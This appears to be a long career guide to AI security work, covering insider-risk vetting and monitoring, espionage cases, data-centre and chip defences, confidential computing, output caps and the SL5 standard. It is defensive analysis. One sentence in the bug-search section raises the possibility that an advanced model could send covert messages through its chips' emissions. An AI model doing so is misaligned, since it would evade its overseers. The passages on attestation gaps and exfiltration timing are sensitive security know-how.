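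Compartmentalisation is RAND's term for limiting who can see sensitive research. At ISL2 it is little more than a habit of not sharing that research widely. At ISL3 each compartment has a name, a list of authorised people and its own confidentiality agreement, and the company's sign-on system enforces the list. At ISL4 separate encryption should stop even a planted employee from reaching more than one domain.

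The benefit of limiting researchers' access to secret projects depends on how many projects each one needs for their work. Suppose a developer has 1,000 researchers and ten secret projects. If everyone can read everything, one thief can take all ten projects, and any leak has 1,000 suspects. If each researcher can read only one project, a thief gets one and a leak has about 100 suspects. But if each researcher needs three projects, a thief gets three and a leak has about 300 suspects. RAND expects this problem to be particularly hard at ISL5, where nobody may work in more than one of the top compartments, because AI researchers often combine ideas from several areas.

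Offices also need restricted areas. The Financial Times, relayed by Constantin (2026), reported in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that OpenAI walls off parts of its offices with "tented spaces" and turnstiles. At Meta, the Superintelligence Lab occupies a building that other staff can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. The newspaper cited a person familiar with each company's plans, so these descriptions aren't official.

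### Vetting people before and after hiring

In its filing with the US stock-market regulator, made before its shares began trading in November 2026, Anthropic wrote that it had been targeted, and expected to be targeted again, "by individuals seeking employment under false identities". It also warned that state-backed groups and competitors could put pressure on staff after they join. Companies list many possible risks in such filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, but Anthropic described the false-identity applications as something that had already happened. The passage Constantin quotes doesn't give the number of cases or identify who was behind them.

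Ordinary checks can catch some impostors. A recruiter can confirm that the person in the video interview matches the identity document and is the person who turns up on the first day. Calling former employers on an independently found number is safer than using the one the applicant supplies, which could belong to a friend. These checks matter more when a company hires remotely and sends new staff a laptop by post.

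Checks on identity and work history won't catch a real person with a real career who is working for somebody else. RAND calls this candidate placement, and describes intelligence services that spend years training their own people to be strong applicants for sensitive posts. It considers such people difficult to detect even with ISL4 measures.

Vetting also has to continue after hiring. Ding had worked for several Silicon Valley companies before Google hired him in 2019, and prosecutors dated the first uploads to 2022, so even a perfect check when he was hired would probably have found nothing. According to prosecutors, he never told Google about his ties to the two Chinese companies. An annual declaration of outside jobs and investments would have made him either disclose those ties or lie in writing, and a company can act on a false declaration much more easily than on a suspicion.

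The last check happens when people leave. An exit interview should cover which ideas are confidential because, as RAND notes, former employees may not realise that something they know is a company secret. The company should also review what the person downloaded in the weeks before leaving. Ding's final download came less than two weeks before he resigned, though he made it from his personal account, which Google's ordinary monitoring may not have covered.

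*AI Security Priorities*, by Gekker and colleagues, includes government background checks for sensitive staff in its ranking of projects. The case for them is that a government can check applicants against intelligence files that no private checker can see. A shared system could also stop someone whom one developer rejected for good reason from applying to the next.

RAND asks for cleared staff, or an equivalent check, only at ISL5 and only for specific insights. Wider checks would be difficult because many AI researchers grew up abroad, where an American agency may struggle to verify their history. A scheme that works well only for citizens could exclude some of the people a developer most needs. A single check at hiring would probably have missed Ding. An intelligence agency might have noticed his application to a Chinese government talent programme, but he applied more than a year after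 his first upload. Repeat checks would therefore make Gekker and colleagues' proposal more useful, but also more expensive.

### Watching for warning signs

At ISL3, RAND recommends software that learns each person's usual behaviour and flags departures from it, such as downloads from an unfamiliar project, a login from a new country, or large uploads to a personal account. Comparing records that nobody normally compares can also help. Prosecutors said that while Ding was in China promoting his company, an intern used his Google badge to make it seem that Ding was working in his office. The badge swipes alone would have looked normal, but comparing them with Ding's login location might have revealed a contradiction.

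Real spies are rare, so even a good monitor mostly flags innocent people. Suppose a developer has 5,000 staff, two of whom are stealing secrets. Its monitor catches 90% of thieves and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. On average it flags 1.8 thieves (90% of 2) and about 50 innocent people (1% of 4,998). The chance that a flagged person is a thief is therefore:

1.8 ÷ (1.8 + 50) = 3.5%, or about one in 29

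The table shows how the result changes under other invented settings.

| How the developer checks staff | Thieves flagged, of 2 | Innocent people flagged | Chance that a flagged person is a thief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 1% | 1.8 | 50 | 3.5% |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 1.8 | 5 | 26% |
| Catches 60%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 1.2 | 5 | 19% |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 1%, then a reviewer keeps 90% of the thieves and 5% of the innocent | 1.6 | 2.5 | 39% |

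The third monitor misses far more thieves than the first, but its alerts are more trustworthy because it raises a tenth as many false alarms. It isn't necessarily the better choice, since missing a thief may do more harm than several unnecessary reviews. The combination in the last row may be the most practical, but it works only if the reviewer uses different evidence from the monitor, because looking at the same odd download again adds nothing.

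False alarms also add up. If the monitor runs every month and makes its 1% of mistakes at random, it will flag about 570 innocent people at least once in a year. In practice, the same few researchers work at night and move enormous files, so the monitor would flag fewer people but flag some of them repeatedly. Those people need a note in the system explaining what is normal for them. The figure of two thieves in 5,000 is illustrative, and if the true number is smaller, a flagged person is even less likely to be a thief.

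The analyst's job is therefore mostly to clear people of suspicion, quickly and without their managers hearing about it. A good analyst first looks for an innocent explanation, such as an event in the project calendar, a change of team or a planned data migration. Someone who enjoys pursuing suspects more than clearing them could do a lot of damage in this job.

### Investigating, and handing a case to the police

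On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a conference room television. Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, relaying the Financial Times, reports that they found it during a routine check. RAND had added planted devices to its list of routes ten weeks earlier. One of its examples is a carved wooden seal that the Soviet Union gave the US embassy in Moscow in 1945. US intelligence did not find the listening device inside it until 1952.

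AP's *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* describes the investigation, based on the criminal complaint and OpenAI's statement. The room had no camera when somebody planted the recorder, so OpenAI added one. According to the FBI, the new camera filmed an engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, entering the room and checking behind the television. Other cameras had recorded him near the room half a dozen times in September, although he was not authorized to use it. OpenAI used its own models to work out what the device was and where it came from, and referred the case to the FBI. The FBI arrested Alfozan in October, and OpenAI fired him the same day.

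Prosecutors charged him with using a device to intercept conversations, and he pleaded not guilty on 6 November. In a 23 November filing, they said they had found hundreds of audio files on his personal computer, including dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings and conversations in September, many covering possible trade secrets. He had kept AI transcripts of some recordings and appeared to have put some on Dropbox, according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026). Prosecutors also said he was in frequent contact with people affiliated with the Saudi government.

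Alfozan denies stealing trade secrets for Saudi Arabia. His lawyer says he has no special or covert ties to the Saudi government and gave investigators access to his phone. Some of his Saudi contacts were public. Antena 3 reports that the Saudi communications minister attended a round table he hosted in San Francisco in September. OpenAI said it had no indication that he improperly accessed weights, source code or customer data.

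Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026) reports that Judge Alex Tse refused bail in October because he saw a significant risk that Alfozan would flee. In November another judge, Vince Chhabria, questioned whether Alfozan should stay in custody unless the government produced evidence for a more serious charge. Combs's *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (2026) reported on 25 November that he had since been released.

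One allegation against Alfozan bears directly on RAND's warning that an AI assistant can show employees more than they should see. Prosecutors say he repeatedly asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, about the company's meetings with the Saudi communications ministry and with Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company. The complaint says he also asked about meeting rooms, their capacities and calendars. Staff routinely ask assistants such questions, so his queries would prove little on their own. But they leave a written record that a conversation with a colleague would not, and an investigator who already has a suspect should read it early.

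By leaving the suspect unaware while it added a camera, OpenAI got better evidence than the recorder alone could provide, but a possible spy kept his access for some days longer. Prosecutors describe a different approach by Google in another case, in which they accuse Samaneh Ghandali and two others of stealing trade secrets. A US Department of Justice indictment accuses her of moving hundreds of Google files to channels on an outside messaging platform. According to California Insider's *Ex-Google Engineers Charged With Stealing Phone Processor Secrets to Send to Iran*, Google's internal security system flagged her activity, and the company revoked her access in August 2023. She then signed a sworn statement that she had shared nothing confidential outside Google, and prosecutors say she later searched for ways to delete communications. These are allegations, but they show how confronting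 someone early can stop a leak and also prompt them to destroy evidence.

Company lawyers should join an investigation before anyone reads an employee's messages. A corporate investigator can examine the company's own systems but can't get a search warrant for a home or a personal phone. Former intelligence officers may find these limits frustrating at first. Investigators should record who copied which file, and when, and leave motives, which are hard to prove, to prosecutors.

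Ding's case shows how hard it is to prove economic espionage. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that Judge Chhabria threw out the espionage counts in August but let the theft convictions stand. He found too little evidence that Ding had known or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to a day less than 12 months in prison, nearly twice the top of the standard range of zero to six months, followed by two years of supervised release, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has imposed sanctions on his business network, MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret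 theft* reports.

The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" in his August ruling, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. At sentencing he called it a "systematic, brazen effort", Mint reports. The uploads went on for nearly a year, which should worry developers whichever description is right. If a disorganised thief can do that at Google, a trained one could presumably do better. A sentence of under a year may not deter many people, so developers shouldn't rely on the courts to prevent theft.

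### Executives as targets

Senior executives know more secrets than most engineers, and few people will question their friendships. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November 2026. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reports that he had admitted an affair with a woman whom US officials suspect of spying for China. China denies any espionage, and Nvidia's board doesn't think company or national secrets were compromised. Nobody has shown publicly that the woman obtained anything from him.

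Whether or not the allegation in that case is true, the method is an old one. RAND lists seduction among the human-intelligence routes an attacker might use, and notes that particular people are easy to approach because the AI research community is small and has conferences and social events. Catherine Marinis-Yaqub, a former CIA officer at the consultancy Control Risks, trains executives to spot seemingly chance encounters at gyms and coffee shops. Eric O'Neill, who used to work in FBI counter-intelligence, told Fortune that an approach may begin with a business introduction or on a dating app. His warning signs are a relationship that moves unusually fast, repeated questions about sensitive business, requests to meet influential colleagues, and encouragement to keep secrets.

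Most new relationships show at least one of these signs, so, like the monitor in the base-rate example, they produce many false alarms. They are more useful to the executive, who knows the whole story, than to a security officer watching from outside. It is also easier to brief executives before anything has happened than to warn them once they have become attached. Aernout Reijmer, a former head of security at the chip-equipment maker ASML who now runs a cybersecurity business, guesses that 90% of companies completely ignore the risk. Even at companies that pay attention, the security team has no veto over the boss's private life.

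### What the work costs everyone else

Insider-risk work first harms employees' privacy. At ISL3, the company records what people do on its systems, and at ISL4 it also seeks information about their relationships, travel and social media. An employee who accepts having their work activity recorded may reasonably refuse to share these personal details. Developers can limit the harm by monitoring work accounts but not personal ones, deleting the files of people whom the team has cleared, and logging what investigators look at. Investigators are a serious insider risk too, because they can read more of their colleagues' data than almost anyone.

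Nationality is a poor warning sign, though suspicion tends to fall on foreign-born staff. The engineers in two of these cases came from China and Saudi Arabia, and Antena 3 reports that Alfozan was OpenAI's only Saudi employee. But if 2,000 of the invented developer's 5,000 staff were born abroad, including both thieves, screening by birthplace would still put 1,998 innocent people under suspicion, 40 times as many as the monitor flagged. It would also miss any citizen whom a foreign service or competitor had recruited. Publicised cases may exaggerate the pattern, because a theft for a foreign government gets more attention than an engineer who quietly takes files to an American rival.

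Someone who feels watched because of their nationality is also less likely to report that a stranger at a conference asked odd questions, and such reports are among the best information a counter-intelligence team gets. US law generally bars employers from rejecting applicants over national origin. It is safer, legally and practically, to act on conduct, such as undeclared outside work, entering rooms a person has no reason to enter, or copying files from other people's projects.

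The loss of open research is harder to measure. AI researchers are used to discussing ideas freely. RAND thinks this makes them vulnerable to elicitation, but it is also one reason the field has moved so fast. ISL4 adds reviews of publications and limits on travel. RAND takes no position on which insights should be secret, and it points out that some give an advantage for only a few weeks. Keeping an insight secret when rivals will find it by next month slows the developer's own staff with almost no benefit, so a security team should ask researchers how long each secret is likely to last.

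An insider-risk team can also make employees afraid to raise safety concerns. RAND sensibly puts whistleblower protection at ISL2, before most of the surveillance. Someone joining such a team should ask whether it investigates leaks to journalists and regulators the same way as leaks to foreign intelligence services.

### Openings, pay and experience

Developers are looking for more people to do this work, although the best-known figures are ambiguous. They come from Revelio Labs, a company that tracks hiring trends, in data compiled by Reuters.

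| Company | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to mid-November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 14 | 33 |
| OpenAI | Not given | 9 | 22 |
| Nvidia | Not given | Not given | 16 |

Ma describes these as people the companies hired. *Help wanted*, the Reuters report as published in The Straits Times, says that companies are "posting" more explicit counter-intelligence roles, which suggests that Revelio counted adverts. Neither article settles the question, but adverts are more likely, partly because Ma drew on Reuters and partly because salary ranges usually come from adverts. A company may advertise one post twice, fill several from one advert, or never fill it, so Anthropic does not necessarily employ 56 counter-intelligence staff, the sum of its three figures. On either reading, demand at both developers more than doubled between 2025 and 2026, though from a small base.

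Most of the salaries fall between $200,000 and $500,000. Anthropic's range for a detection and response engineer falls within that, so the new posts seem to pay about as much as good technical ones. A former public servant would probably get a large pay rise. Two people who earn their living from this market say that talent is scarce. Kathy Lavinder, a security recruiter, gives this as the reason for the pay, and Christopher Falkenberg, a former Secret Service agent who runs a risk-management firm, says that demand exceeds the supply of people with relevant experience.

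OpenAI's adverts suggest it is putting more emphasis on counter-intelligence. In 2024 it asked for five years' experience in a related field when advertising for an insider-risk investigator. In November 2026 it was advertising for a senior global security investigator, with counter-intelligence as a key skill. These may be different jobs at different levels, though, and Reuters gives neither a salary nor a required number of years' experience for the newer one. ASML, by comparison, asks for at least ten years of counter-intelligence experience for an intelligence officer in Taiwan.

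Anthropic has recruited from the US intelligence community for what the Financial Times calls "internal risk" roles, and in August 2025 OpenAI made Aristedes Mahairas, who spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, its global head of corporate security. Former officers know how intelligence recruiters approach people, but much of the daily work is closer to fraud detection at a bank, where analysts also sort a few real cases from many false alarms. A bank investigator who can write a database query and interview people calmly could be a strong candidate, even if the job advert seems aimed at former intelligence officers.

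## Protecting AI from inside cloud, data-centre and chip companies

A developer's insider-risk team watches the developer's staff, but many of the people who could get at a model work for other companies. Developers train and run many of their models on rented machines, in buildings that other companies guard, using chips from a few suppliers. A technician who swaps a failed disk, an administrator at a cloud provider or a firmware engineer at a chipmaker may be able to do more damage than most of the developer's employees, and the developer can't read their messages or check their travel. Their employers need security staff too, and some of those jobs protect frontier AI as directly as a job at OpenAI or Anthropic.

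### From the disk to the chip

Before a model can answer a question, its weights must move from disks, across the data centre's network and through a server's ordinary memory to the accelerators, the specialised chips that do most of the arithmetic. A different company may be in charge of each stage.

On a rented cloud, the provider owns the disks, but the developer decides which accounts can read the files and can keep the encryption keys to itself. Broken disks still need protection because they may hold a complete checkpoint. Anthropic's advert for a *Data Center Security Engineer* focuses on disks and other hardware that keeps its contents when the power goes off.

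Each server also contains a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer that lets administrators restart or reinstall the machine remotely. An intruder who controls the BMC works below the operating system, where ordinary security software detects very little. Fluidstack, which builds and runs data centres for AI companies, calls these controllers "one of the most under-defended surfaces in the industry" in its job advert *Security Engineer, Bare Metal* (2026). The engineer would look after every server from purchase to disposal.

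Chip makers decide most of an accelerator's defences during design, so a developer that wants a missing feature usually has to wait for a later chip.

| Where the weights are | Who usually controls security | Posts that protect them |
|---|---|---|
| On disks | Cloud provider or site operator runs the hardware; developer sets permissions | Storage security or key-management engineer |
| On the network | Whoever runs the cluster | Network security engineer |
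| In the server | The server's owner, relying on firmware from its makers | Firmware or server security engineer |
| On the accelerator | Chipmaker designs the defences; the server's owner installs updates | Hardware security engineer, cryptographer |
| Anywhere in the building | Site operator, often with contract guards | Physical security lead |
| Nowhere yet, because the chip is still in production | Chipmaker, its factory and the factory's suppliers | Supply-chain security or counter-intelligence officer |

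### How companies divide the duties

No full contract between a frontier developer and its data-centre supplier seems to be public. Job adverts are the best evidence of who does what, because companies hire people to carry out the duties they have accepted.

According to Anthropic's August 2026 advert for an *Engineering Manager, Hardware Platform Security*, the company is expanding from traditional clouds into its own buildings, partner sites and colocation (rented space in someone else's data centre). It is taking over work that cloud providers "used to abstract away", including checks on firmware and on the code that starts each machine. Customers of ordinary clouds therefore mostly rely on the provider for those checks. The table shows how the work appears to be divided, based on Anthropic's adverts.

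| Duty | Rented cloud | Site that a partner runs for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Guards and doors | Provider | Partner, under contract; developer inspects |
| Firmware and start-up checks | Provider | Developer |
| Repairs | Provider | Partner's technicians, through the developer's systems |
| Deciding who may read the weights | Developer | Developer |

Before a data centre opens, Anthropic's *Lead, Data Center Security Delivery (Construction to Operations)* must confirm that the operating company has its guards, procedures and alarms in place and is meeting its contractual security obligations. The lead can withhold security sign-off. Applicants must have held an operator, landlord or vendor to such obligations before, relying on evidence rather than assurances.

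Fluidstack is hiring for the other side of this kind of contract. Its *Security Lead, Deployment & Ops* is the one person responsible for keeping the company's security promises to customers and meeting every contractual milestone. The two adverts show that both sides treat security as something a customer can demand and check, but neither names the other company, so they don't show what any particular contract requires.

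Written promises can be hard to enforce. When a server fails at a partner's site, the developer wants the machine cut off from the network at once, a door that opens only for the technician with the repair order, and, before the machine rejoins the cluster, proof that nobody has changed its firmware. Building all of this is part of Anthropic's *Data Center Security Engineer* (2026) job, which is separate from the storage job with the same title. Anthropic wrote in April that many of its rules still relied on people following procedure "rather than technical enforcement", and that isolating a machine was in some cases a manual step.

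An applicant on either side should ask who can stop a site from opening, how quickly the operator must report an incident, and whether the developer can inspect without warning. These terms matter a lot after a theft, and job adverts don't include them.

### Confidential computing, step by step

Confidential computing extends encryption's protection to the moment when a chip is using the weights, which matters most on a machine that somebody else controls. In outline, a full version works like this:

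1. The developer encrypts the weights and keeps the key in a separate key service. The site operator stores only the encrypted copy.
2. The accelerator starts. Its maker gave it a unique secret key in the factory, which software on the server can't read. The start-up code checks that the maker signed the firmware, and records a short fingerprint of each program it loads.
3. The key service sends the accelerator a random number. The accelerator signs the number together with the fingerprints, which stops an attacker from reusing an old answer. Engineers call this signed proof attestation.
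4. The key service checks the signature against the chipmaker's records and the fingerprints against a list of approved software. If both match, it sends the key in a form that only this accelerator can open.
5. The accelerator blocks the rest of the server from part of its own memory, decrypts the weights there and runs the model. It encrypts the results before it lets the server back in.

Large models need many accelerators at once, so the chips also have to check each other's identity and encrypt the traffic between them.

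Someone who steals a disk or taps a cable then gets nothing useful. A cloud administrator with full control of the server can switch the machine off but can't read the weights. If an intruder installs altered firmware, its fingerprint won't match, so the key service won't release the key.

Attestation proves only which program is running. If an approved program has a flaw that leaks the weights, running it in protected memory won't stop the leak. The list of approved programs is therefore nearly as sensitive as the key. Attestation also doesn't stop someone who trains another model on the model's answers, or a bribed employee of the developer who can approve new software.

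The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft set of requirements for reaching RAND's highest security level, is the most detailed public account of the remaining gaps. On Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators, memory protection depends on a secure area in the server's main processor, so a flaw there could expose the accelerator too. Vendors also exclude physical attacks from their products' security guarantees, although the weights are decrypted inside the chip while it works.

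Thiergart and colleagues also describe "composition attacks", in which an intruder who controls the server runs approved operations in an unintended order, so that together they leak information that none of them would leak alone. Existing products don't prevent this. A research design from 2024, Ascend-CC, has the chip's firmware check the order of the operations. A developer could instead combine many operations into one verified program. This needs no help from the chipmaker but is more work for the developer.

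Confidential computing also moves trust to the chipmaker, because anyone who stole its signing keys could make a fake accelerator look genuine to every developer that uses its chips. That is a good reason to work on security at a chipmaker, but specialists also work elsewhere. The agenda for a July 2026 workshop on AI data-centre security run by the US standards agency NIST (2026) included talks on protected computing or attestation from the chip designer Qualcomm and the server maker HPE, and a talk from Amazon's cloud business comparing security in AI and scientific computing.

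### Capping what can leave

Suppose an intruder gets past all of this and can read 2 terabytes of decrypted weights. Hardware caps the only connection out of the building at 1 megabyte a second. Copying the weights takes:

2,000,000 megabytes ÷ 1 megabyte a second = 2,000,000 seconds, or about 23 days

Over an ordinary 10-gigabit connection, the same theft would take 27 minutes. The cap gives the security team more time to notice, and the table shows how likely they are to do so if they have a 10% chance each day. All the input values are invented.

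| What the thief does | Time needed | Chance that nobody notices in time |
|---|---|---|
| Uses an uncapped 10-gigabit connection | 27 minutes | Nearly 100% |
| Uses the full capped connection | 23 days | 9% |
| Rounds the weights to a quarter of their size first | 6 days | 54% |
| Finds ten capped connections | 2.3 days | 78% |
| Uses a tenth of the cap, so the daily chance of notice falls to 1% | 231 days | 10% |

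Going slowly barely helps the thief in the last row, because each day is safer but the theft takes ten times as many days. Finding extra connections helps the thief a great deal, so a network engineer has to count every route out of the building, including maintenance links and backups.

A cap also limits legitimate work. A token of text takes up about four bytes, so 1 megabyte a second allows roughly 250,000 tokens a second, enough for 5,000 AI agents each writing 50 tokens a second. That would probably be enough for a research team. A public service with a million people using it at once would need 200 megabytes a second, and at that speed an attacker could copy out the weights in under three hours.

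The cap in the *SL5 Standard* is for systems a developer uses internally, and it works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave. Thiergart and colleagues suggest saving capacity by deleting a model's reasoning text before sending its answer. They haven't settled on a figure for the cap. No practical cap would protect algorithmic insights, since a page of code would pass through in a few milliseconds.

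### The SL5 standard and the people writing it

RAND defined SL5 in 2024 but did not design a building that would meet it. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project that began in March 2025, is trying to design one. When it finished its first draft in March 2026, its technical group had 100 people from AI developers, government and data-centre companies.

The draft covers only the measures that take years to prepare:

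- **Network.** The whole system has no connection to the outside world. The weights stay in "weight enclaves", each inside a single building, where only tested and signed code can run. Links between buildings pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so a flaw in one isn't enough.
- **Buildings.** The rules adapt those for US intelligence agencies' secure rooms. There are no wireless devices or video-conferencing equipment, and windows only where safety codes require them. Two people with the highest internal clearance must always be present. Shielded racks around the weights cut radio leakage by 100 decibels, which means to a ten-billionth of its power.
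- **Chips.** Accelerators need the confidential-computing features described above, plus protection against physical tampering.
- **People.** Every job gets one of five sensitivity levels. Staff fill in a disclosure form modelled on the one for US security clearances, and the company screens them again every 13 to 18 months.
- **Data.** Anything from outside waits in a separate area for screening, although the draft concedes that today's screening can't reliably catch skilled attackers.

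Some of the draft's choices reflect what AI companies would tolerate. Thiergart, who now runs the group, argued in 2025 that government clearances were too slow for the industry and that frontier engineers would refuse to move to the desert to be near a data centre. The draft therefore uses private vetting, and it allows offices in cities such as San Francisco to join the closed network if they meet the same physical rules. It leaves open whether private vetting is good enough against a state.

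The approval process for buildings looks even weaker, because the developer's own chief security officer or site manager would certify that a building meets the rules. The draft lists the value of this self-certification as an open question. I expect a manager under pressure to open a site would find reasons to approve it.

The Task Force wants developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch on SL5 within six months of deciding to. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, an earlier description from its host, the Institute for Security and Technology, gave three to six months. Even six months is short, so most of the work has to happen beforehand. Chipmakers can't add the hardware features once a design has gone to the factory. Buildings also need early planning. The Security Industry Association (2026), a trade body, wants security staff involved before a company buys land or signs a lease, because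 a badly chosen site can need expensive fixes later.

This makes the chipmakers' cooperation crucial, but there is little evidence of it. The draft thanks 19 people by name, including OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy and Fluidstack's, but lists none as a current employee of a large chipmaker or one of the biggest clouds. The list was unfinished, and chip providers did take part in the group that advises on strategy, but the draft is not a commitment from Nvidia.

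The draft doesn't estimate a cost. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, the first author of RAND's 2024 report, thinks that full-scale facilities would need tens of billions of dollars, and that the US government should own them and public-private partnerships should run them. Nevo doesn't separate the cost of security from the cost of the data centres. The only other guide is an old rule of thumb for ordinary buildings, that physical security takes 1–1.5% of construction costs, which would be $100 million to $150 million on a $10 billion campus. The Security Industry Association (2025) says many projects now need more, though its members sell security equipment.

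RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes SL5 data centres that only run finished models, and concludes that companies or governments could build them now with proven technology. The software inside would rarely change, few people could enter, and hardware would let data flow in only one direction across some internal boundaries. RAND recommends these data centres for national security and emergency response. The Task Force's goal seems much further off, because it wants a secure facility for developing new models, where AI systems do research and write new code all day.

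The SL5 Task Force is hiring people to find out what works. MATS's *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)* describes plans to build a prototype data centre with frontier developers in 2026. Fellows on the project need a degree in computer science or electrical engineering, or similar experience, plus at least three years in security or infrastructure engineering and a record of leading a project. Experience of building secure rooms or buying hardware from trustworthy suppliers helps. People who want detailed instructions are told not to apply. Permanent staff hired through Security Level 5's *Member of Technical Staff, Security / Engineering / Research* posting would also attack their own designs.

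The job site Simplify's *Security Level 5* page listed 13 vacancies in August and gave the prototype's size as 1 to 2 megawatts. Fluidstack wants to deliver at least 10 gigawatts of computing, thousands of times as much. A small prototype can show whether researchers will tolerate the security rules, but not whether guarding, repairs and deliveries would still work on a site with thousands of contractors.

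### Searching for bugs, and other physical and hardware posts

Anthropic has advertised for a security engineer to find listening devices and unauthorised radio transmitters in its data centres, according to *AI-jättarna slåss om oväntad kompetens*, an article on the Swedish business site Dagens PS. The engineer would also stop equipment from leaking information through the electromagnetic signals it emits. The pay converts to about $320,000 to $405,000 a year.

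A hidden transmitter is probably a bigger worry than a hidden microphone, because few people hold secret conversations beside loud servers. A transmitter would let a thief send data out without being limited by the cap on the official connection, and even a very slow one could send an encryption key. Thiergart and colleagues add that an advanced model could potentially send its own messages by varying its chips' emissions, though they present this as a possibility, not something anyone has seen.

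Anthropic's *Offensive Hardware Security Engineer, Platform Security* (2026) has the same pay range. The engineer looks for flaws in the code that starts processors, network switches and BMCs, and is responsible for each flaw until the fix is in production and a later update can't remove it unnoticed. Anthropic prefers eight years' experience and at least five talks as first author at leading security conferences. Very few people can have both, so an applicant with the required skills shouldn't be put off by lacking them.

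Fluidstack asks for a security lead who has ten years' experience securing very large data centres, can read construction documents, and is willing to travel half the time. Much of the job is managing contract guards and making sure that expensive equipment doesn't go missing between delivery and installation.

ASML is further from the weights than any of these employers. It makes the machines that print advanced chips, and its biggest customer, TSMC, uses them in Taiwan to make Nvidia's chips. The intelligence officer ASML wants in Taiwan would investigate suspected industrial espionage and sabotage in the region, according to Dagens PS. The Straits Times reports that ASML also has an Intelligence Fusion Centre and in 2024 hired Sebastian Reyn, a former deputy director of Dutch military intelligence.

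This work matters to AI because a shortage of advanced chips holds back Chinese developers, and stolen manufacturing secrets could end it sooner. It doesn't stop anyone from copying a model. A former intelligence officer who knows Taiwan and cares about the chip problem could easily do more good at ASML than at an AI developer in San Francisco. The advert doesn't list pay.

### Choosing between a supplier and a developer

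Limited evidence suggests that AI developers pay more than these companies. The comparison below adds four adverts to those already described: Anthropic's *Data Center Physical Security Lead*, now closed; Fluidstack's *Senior Data Center Physical Security Engineer* and *Security Engineer, Threat Intelligence*; and a principal security engineer role at Equinix, a large data-centre operator.

| Employer | Post | Base salary |
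|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Physical security lead | $365,000–435,000 |
| Anthropic | Data-centre security engineer (machine fleet) | $320,000–405,000 |
| Anthropic | Security delivery lead | $290,000–365,000 |
| Fluidstack | Security lead, deployment and operations | $280,000–300,000 |
| Fluidstack | Threat intelligence engineer | $220,000–280,000 |
| Fluidstack | Senior physical security engineer | $150,000–250,000 |
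| Equinix | Principal security engineer, Dallas | $155,000–233,000 |

The closest match is between Anthropic's delivery lead and Fluidstack's security lead, who both see a site through from groundbreaking. The midpoint of Anthropic's pay range is about 13% higher, though shares could widen or narrow the gap. None of these figures comes from a chipmaker or one of the three biggest cloud companies.

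An engineer at a supplier can reduce risk at several developers. In the invented example used earlier to weigh up this career, the last person hired onto a developer's security team removed 0.01 percentage points of theft risk a year. An engineer at a chipmaker whose fix removed only 0.003 points at each of five developers would remove 0.015 in total. The fix would also weaken the objection that a thief who fails at one developer will try another, at least where the next developer uses the same chips. But a supplier's mistake could also expose several developers at once. For example, one security job at Fluidstack involves protecting the boundary between customers who share its machines, some of whom Fluidstack describes as among "the most targeted in AI".

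The drawback of these jobs is that the work may not stay focused on AI. A cloud provider also serves banks, shops and hospitals, and a manager may move a good engineer to whichever customer complains most. Before accepting, an applicant should ask which team looks after the AI clusters and whether the job is on that team. Fluidstack's customers are AI companies, but speed is one of its stated operating principles, and a security lead there will often have to ask for more time.

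Influence is harder to compare. A chip engineer can change the design, but customers help decide which features are worth building, and a developer that buys accelerators in bulk can push for improvements. Outsiders sometimes have influence too. According to Chaver, a feature that lets Nvidia's chips confirm their location began with a proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, which the Trump administration later took up in its AI plan.

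A developer probably suits people who want to work on AI all day and can get other companies to keep their promises. Cloud providers suit identity, storage and network engineers who like making changes that take effect on a million machines. Chaver counts engineers with that background among the people the field most lacks, so a few years there also makes a later move easier. A data-centre operator suits someone from construction security, the military or Linux administration who would enjoy setting up a programme from nothing. Chipmakers suit patient people, because a firmware or cryptography specialist who joins one this year may wait until 2029 to see their work protect a model.

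## Protecting AI from government

AI developers can't arrest spies, and neither they nor their suppliers can read a foreign intelligence service's messages. RAND expected that reaching SL5 would probably take help from national security agencies. The American and British governments have started to offer some of that help. The bodies involved differ a lot in how directly they protect AI and how stable their jobs are.

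### What a company can't do for itself

A developer's detection team sees an attack only when it reaches the developer's own network, while an intelligence agency may learn of it during the planning. Sharing that knowledge is difficult because the agency must either find someone at the developer with a security clearance (a government's permission to see classified information) or rewrite the warning so that it doesn't reveal the source. The rewritten warning may arrive late, or may include an address for an engineer to block but leave out who uses it.

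Companies also hesitate to share what they know. Chris Meserole runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In his testimony to Congress, *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), he said that many developers already have voluntary channels to the government. He asked for clearer guidance on what antitrust and export-control law lets companies tell each other, and on when information they give an agency could become public. Without that guidance, a cautious lawyer may stop a security engineer from reporting an attempted break-in.

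Governments can also investigate with search warrants, prosecute, and check job applicants against intelligence files. Only governments can deter other states, through sanctions, criminal charges or retaliation, and Gekker and colleagues' experts ranked this deterrence as most important.

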